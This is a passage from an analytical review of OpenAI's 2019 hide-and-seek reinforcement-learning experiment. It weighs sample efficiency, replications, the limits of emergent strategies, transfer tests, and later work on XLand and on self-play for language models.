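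The method also requires putting the world into any chosen position. A simulator can do this instantly, but with physical robots somebody would have to put the boxes and ramps back before each game. The method therefore helps The Batch's robots less than the halved number of samples suggests.

### Prior knowledge

The largest reduction in the number of games comes from *AgentGarten*, the October 2026 restaging in which agents write down what they have learned for the next round. Hiders built a shelter by round 4, and seekers crossed walls with a ramp by round 10. At five games per round, that is at most 20 and 50 games, compared with about 25 million and 100 million for the 2019 agents. Taken literally, the ratio for shelters is more than a million to one.

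The abstract of the MirroS report contrasts "just 4 rounds" with millions for conventional reinforcement learning, but the body states that the numbers reflect different ways of learning and are not a direct ratio of sample efficiency. This caveat deserves more weight than the abstract's comparison.

In the newer game, one hider prepared the scene and then handed over to one seeker, whereas the 2019 agents mostly played in teams. The newer players ran on GPT-6 Astra, a large OpenAI model, and acted by writing short Python programs, so one decision could cover a whole series of movements. Their task was harder in one respect, because they saw only video images, while the 2019 agents received the exact positions of the objects in view.

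The 2019 agents could learn only through tiny changes to their network, spread over millions of games. An *AgentGarten* player can write after a single failure that the ramp stood too far from the wall, and the next player can read this and move the ramp closer. Such a note works only because the model already learned about ramps and walls in pretraining, which the count of 20 games doesn't include.

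OpenAI's video and paper were widely discussed online for years before anyone trained GPT-6 Astra, so its training data probably included descriptions of hiders building shelters and seekers fetching ramps. This is an inference, but if it is right, the two milestones are weak evidence that the model discovered these strategies itself. A better test would use a game whose winning strategies nobody has written about.

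Even so, *AgentGarten* comes closer than the other work to what The Batch asked for. A physical robot could survive fifty games. The Batch had suggested getting there through meta-learning, in which an agent learns how to learn new tasks quickly, and pretraining on human text seems to have served a similar purpose.

### Who has repeated the result

Baker and colleagues got the result more than once. They plot three separate training runs, and they also saw all six stages with one hider against one seeker, and when each agent had its own network, though this took more play. It is harder for other groups to repeat the result, partly because training uses enormous batches. Mei and colleagues tried to run the environment on other available training systems and found that none could handle the scale.

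Their own replication is the closest to the original, and it confirms the progression from chasing to ramp defence, which covers four of the original six stages. They describe the 2019 paper as having discovered four stages and do not mention surfing. In the smaller game of Chen and colleagues, the progression also stops at ramp defence, as it did in OpenAI's own version of that small arena. Neither replication is fully independent, because Wu worked on all three papers, but the code and the machines were new.

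Kamal, Niazi and Afzal had no such connection, but their *Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023) changed the experiment far more. Its agents could fly, so the researchers left out the ramps. Hiders had to block doors and windows with movable props, and earned a reward for each opening they closed. They also trained on four levels of increasing difficulty that the researchers had designed. In 3.3 million steps of a comparison run without the levels, the hiders learned only to run away.

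Kamal and colleagues report that shelters appeared after 2.3 million steps, against 25 million for OpenAI. OpenAI's figure counts episodes of 240 steps each, or 6 billion steps, so the reduction is more than two-thousandfold, far larger than they report. The comparison is still not fair, because they rewarded the hiders directly for doing what OpenAI's hiders had to discover. They reproduced chasing and a form of shelter building, and they count seekers flying through windows as ramp use, which is generous. They show that a helpful reward and a designed series of lessons, which the autocurriculum was supposed to make unnecessary, can replace a great deal of play.

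None of these replications reaches box surfing, so OpenAI's own evidence is still the only evidence in this group of papers for the last two stages. Training time is a weaker excuse for leaving those stages unchecked than it was in 2019. If Mei and colleagues' fivefold speed-up held for the rest of the progression, a cluster like theirs could play all 458 million games in about a day.

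## How far the result reaches beyond hide-and-seek

Faster computers might let a laboratory replay all six stages in a day, but they would not produce a seventh or show whether the agents had learned anything useful outside the arena. Neither result would imply the other. Agents might endlessly invent new ways to hide and be useless at everything else, or they might stop after six strategies and still have learned a lot about handling boxes.

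### Where the strategies run out

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the range of strategies in their arena is "inherently bounded", and they expect no seventh stage in the game as it stands. Once the hiders have locked every box and ramp and closed their shelter, the seekers have nothing left to move. Both sides can still get faster, but that would not be a new strategy.

To see what the six-stage sequence depends on, the researchers trained agents in seven versions of the arena. Agents went through only four stages or two when the walls were removed, but all six stages appeared with randomly placed walls, even with just one hider and one seeker and with the same number and shape of boxes every time.

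Baker and colleagues conclude that randomising the arena helps new strategies emerge, but their results support a narrower claim. Fixing the teams and the boxes did not stop new strategies from emerging as long as there were walls. The versions without random walls had no inner walls, so the hiders lost building material as well as variety. A lone hider then had to enclose itself using only boxes, within 96 time steps. A cleaner test would have kept one set of walls in the same place in every game. OpenAI came closest to this in a small arena it built for illustration, where the inner walls stayed put and only the doors moved, and agents there still went through four stages.

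Agents competed in the same way in all seven versions of the environment, but in the simplest versions the arms race ended after two stages. Competition can only push agents to find strategies that the environment allows, so the case for open-endedness depends on someone supplying richer environments.

The paper's appendices contain some evidence that richer worlds help. In one variant, Baker and colleagues put food in the middle of the arena. Hiders could eat it for extra reward, but only after the preparation phase and while all the hiders were out of sight. They learned to build their shelters around the food, and the game went through the familiar stages up to ramp defence. In another variant, where hiders guarded food, the researchers expected them to build a large fort around it, but the hiders learned to trap the seekers in a corner.

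These games show that tool use does not depend on one scoring rule, and the second produced another strategy that the designers had not foreseen. The results of a third variant were less encouraging. Its single piece of food disappeared when a hider ate it and reappeared elsewhere in a central square, so the hiders needed a shelter that covered the whole square. When the square's sides were a sixth as long as the arena's, the hiders learned to build one after 15 billion samples. At a fifth, they needed 45 billion. At a quarter, they ignored the food and built a small shelter for themselves. The harder problem did not lead to a more complex solution, because an easier one was available. Longer training might have changed that, but for the progression to be endless, agents would have to keep finding more complex solutions as these became harder to reach.

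### Five new tasks

The agents coped well with slightly larger versions of the game. They had trained with at most three hiders and two ramps, and when Baker and colleagues gave them four to six hiders, or three or four ramps, the hiders' reward fell only gradually. The transfer tests used the same simulator, actions and kinds of object, but they were more demanding because each gave a single agent a task it had never practised.

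Each test compared an agent pretrained on hide-and-seek with one trained from scratch and another pretrained with count-based exploration, which rewards novelty. In four of the tests, Baker and colleagues replaced the last layer of the pretrained network with random numbers, then trained the agent on the new task. They ran each comparison with three random seeds, except for construction from blueprint, where the results varied more and they used six.

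In the object-counting test alone, the researchers froze the agent's network instead of retraining it. They trained only a small classifier that read the network's memory, so the test measured what the memory already contained. The agent is pinned in place and watches six boxes move left or right until they disappear behind walls. Long afterward, it has to predict how many went each way. The hide-and-seek agent did slightly worse than the one pretrained on count-based exploration.

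In the lock and return task, the agent has to find a box in six connected rooms, lock it and go back to where it started. In the sequential lock task, it has to lock four boxes in a set order that it isn't told, using ramps to move between three rooms that have no doors. The hide-and-seek agent did slightly better than both baselines on each task.

The other two tests involved building. In construction from blueprint, the agent has eight boxes and must put one on each of up to four marked sites. Training on hide-and-seek helped slightly here too. In shelter construction, the agent has to enclose a fixed cylinder with three long boxes and five square ones. The simulator sends 100 rays towards the cylinder from the edges of the room, and the agent loses a little reward for every ray that gets through. This test was the closest to what the hiders had been doing for hundreds of millions of games,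 but the hide-and-seek agent ended with the same reward as the agent that started from scratch and took slightly longer to get there.

### Were the skills entangled?

Baker and colleagues think that the agents' skills were "entangled and difficult to fine-tune", meaning that the network had not stored them in separate, reusable parts. They attribute the three gains to reusing features, such as representations of where things are, and think that doing better on the other two tests would have required reusing skills, which is harder. OpenAI adds in its blog post that the agent clearly has the skill to build a shelter but cannot apply it in a new setting after a little training.

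Some of their own results support this. They ran the tests on agents from each of the six stages. On the two building tests, the stage made little difference, and agents from the chasing stage, which had not yet learned to use tools, did about as well as the rest. If shelter building had taught a general skill with boxes, agents from later stages should have done better. So whatever helped with the blueprint, the agents had apparently learned it before they built anything. On lock and return, by contrast, performance improved with every stage, and agents from the last stage did 20 per cent better than those from the first.

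Object counting does not fit the account well. With the network frozen, the test required only a good representation, not skill, so reused features should have helped. Agents from the chasing stage did far better on it than either baseline, but agents from later stages had lost the ability. Hide-and-seek training seems to have created a useful representation and then overwritten it, perhaps because remembering where things went matters more in a chase than in a game about locking boxes.

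The shelter construction result may also have a more mundane explanation. To make the test compatible with the network, the researchers put zeros in place of the missing observations of other players and the preparation phase. In the game, hiders built while the preparation clock was running and the seekers could not move. In the test there were no seekers, and the clock probably looked as if it had already run out. A network that had learned to build under the game's conditions would have lacked the cues to start. This would still be a kind of entanglement, but between the skill and the cues that triggered it. Baker and colleagues did not look inside the network to check, so for now "entangled" describes the failure more than it explains it.

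The tests bear on Marc Toussaint's question in Quanta Magazine about niches and unfamiliar problems. On this evidence, hide-and-seek mostly fitted its agents to a niche. Igor Mordatch was referring to these tests when he said the agents' knowledge might not be organised in a humanlike way. Shelter construction is an example, because a person who has learned to wall themselves in with boxes can wall in a cylinder without starting again.

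### Adding more games

Baker and colleagues predicted that agents would learn more general skills as environments became more diverse and required them to use the same skills in more contexts. DeepMind soon tried something close to this on a large scale.

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a simulated 3D world in which a program generates both the terrain and the rules of the game. The program builds each player's goal from simple relations, such as holding an object, standing near it or seeing another player. Hide-and-seek needs only one relation per side, because the seeker's goal is to see the hider and the hider's is not to be seen. Other games are cooperative, or mix cooperation with competition.

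XLand therefore kept the opponents and added a huge supply of games, with a filter to choose among them. Before the agent trained on a proposed task, it tried the task ten times, and so did a player that acted at random. The system kept the task only if the random player did badly and the agent did clearly better but had not yet mastered the task. The thresholds for too easy and too hard also changed during training.

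Stooke and colleagues kept hide-and-seek out of the training games and used it as a test, citing the OpenAI experiment. They took 13 snapshots of their final agent during training and played every snapshot against every other in 1,000 worlds. Later snapshots were generally better at both hiding and seeking, although the agent had never trained on the game or against the other snapshots. It must have learned the relevant abilities in other games, for example ones where it had to keep sight of a player who was busy with something else.

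The final XLand agent could play many games, but it was a less inventive hider than the 2019 agents, which played only hide-and-seek. It hid by moving away from its opponent, often up a ramp and across to the far side of a platform. Stooke and colleagues do not describe it building shelters. In another test, it threw a slab against a ledge, froze it in place and used it as a ramp, but it failed at tasks that needed several ramps in a row.

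The XLand agent's training transferred to new tasks much better than the hide-and-seek agents' training had. On a set of hand-made tasks, the XLand agent scored 39 per cent of the theoretical maximum reward without practice, and 77 per cent after 100 million more steps of training. An agent that started from scratch scored 9 per cent with the same amount of training and earned nothing on most of the tasks. Pretraining on hide-and-seek had given only a slight advantage over starting from scratch. The two sets of tests are not directly comparable, partly because the XLand agent had been trained with a description of its goal, but the result is what Baker and colleagues predicted.

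It is harder to tell how much competition contributed. When Stooke and colleagues removed the filter that selected tasks, performance on the agents' weaker tasks fell by about 65 per cent, even though the agents still had opponents. The researchers did not try removing the opponents. As training went on, the filter also selected games that were more competitive and had stronger players, so competition may well have supplied some of the useful difficulty.

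### Taking competition away

DeepMind's next XLand experiment had no competition. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, trained one agent only on solo tasks and another on a mixture of solo and fully cooperative tasks. The rules of these tasks were partly hidden. For example, two objects might vanish or turn into something else when they came close together, and the agent had to discover this by experimenting. It got several attempts at each task and could remember the earlier ones.

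On 30 hand-made tasks it had never seen, the solo agent improved from one attempt to the next about as quickly as human players did. That is much closer to the ability Toussaint asked about than anything in the hide-and-seek tests. Instead of a rival, a program found suitable training tasks by favouring those where the agent still seemed to have the most to gain. Agents trained this way did far better than agents that practised on tasks drawn uniformly at random. Bauer and colleagues count the hide-and-seek experiment among the studies that drew their tasks uniformly and relied on the other players to provide the curriculum.

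Variety also helped, since agents that could draw on 25 billion tasks did better on unseen ones than agents limited to 200 million, and a larger network benefited more. The solo agent trained for 100 billion steps, while the six stages of hide-and-seek took about 110 billion, so the amount of practice probably does not explain the difference between them. Network size might explain part of it, since the solo agent's network had 353 million parameters and OpenAI's standard one had 1.6 million.

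The solo agent was still limited to the kinds of situations it had trained on, though their range was much wider. One of the tasks that people could solve and it could not required using one object as a tool to move another. Bauer and colleagues call this situation extremely rare in XLand, and training on billions of varied tasks did not make up for the missing experience. The hide-and-seek agents had used one object to reach another for hundreds of millions of games.

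### From board games to mathematics

Researchers have also asked whether language models can apply skills learned in competitive games to other tasks. They train the models on simple games and then test them on mathematics and science exams, so the gap between training and test is much wider than in hide-and-seek.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models by self-play on noughts and crosses, a very simple form of poker and a negotiation game. The average score of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, rose from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent on eight tests, six of them in mathematics, although this training included no mathematics problems. Training on poker alone raised the average to 43.4 per cent, so the other two games added only about one point.

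This is the best evidence that competition itself can teach something general. When the model instead imitated 25,000 games played by a stronger model, it reached only 39.7. Training against a fixed opponent also worked less well, because the model found weaknesses to exploit and then stopped improving. With self-play, it kept winning about half its games, as expected if the opponent was improving at the same rate.

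But the gains were much smaller for models that had already received more training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points, and a model already trained to reason gained 1.4. Perhaps the games mainly gave a raw model practice at reasoning before answering, which other exercises could have provided. Liu and colleagues compared self-play only with other ways of learning from games, so their results cannot rule this out.

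Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *GameSmith*, though at a different point in training. They cite the hide-and-seek paper for the idea that an opponent that improves with the learner provides a natural curriculum. They had a language model write 26 new games and added them to the three from *SPIRAL*. A small model first imitated a larger model's self-play in these games, then learned from its own. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on 13 tests changed as follows.

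| Training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Imitation, three original games | 60.6 |
| Imitation, reasoning problems that were not games | 60.8 |
| Imitation, enlarged set of games | 62.5 |
| Enlarged set of games, then self-play | 64.9 |

Most of the improvement that Li and colleagues measured came from imitation, when the small model was not competing with anyone. Ordinary reasoning problems were almost as useful as games, and on one of the four models tested they were better by 5.8 points. Self-play then added 0.3 to 2.8 points, depending on the model.

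Variety made a somewhat larger difference. With the amount of material held constant, increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23 raised the score from 59.1 to 63.5. With all 29 families, the score was 62.5, one point lower than with 23, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The improvement over the smallest set is still large enough to take seriously, and how much the model competed did not change.

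The worry about niches also persists. *Stratagem* (2026) describes ordinary self-play as teaching language models heuristics that are specific to one game, because the reward depends only on the final result. The hide-and-seek agents had much the same problem with the cylinder. *Stratagem*'s remedy is to give more weight to games in which the model's reasoning would also make sense elsewhere.

These experiments suggest that variety does more than competition to make skills general. The solo XLand agent learned to handle unfamiliar tasks without any rival, while the hide-and-seek agents trained against strong rivals but could barely reuse what they learned. Competition seems better suited to finding difficult strategies within a given world, and *SPIRAL* is the main reason to think it can also make skills general. But its models, like the players in the *AgentGarten* restaging and unlike the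 2019 agents, had already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Self-play may have brought out ways of reasoning that the models already had. None of these studies settled the matter by training the same network for the same number of steps in the same world, once with many tasks and no opponents, and once with a single task and opponents.
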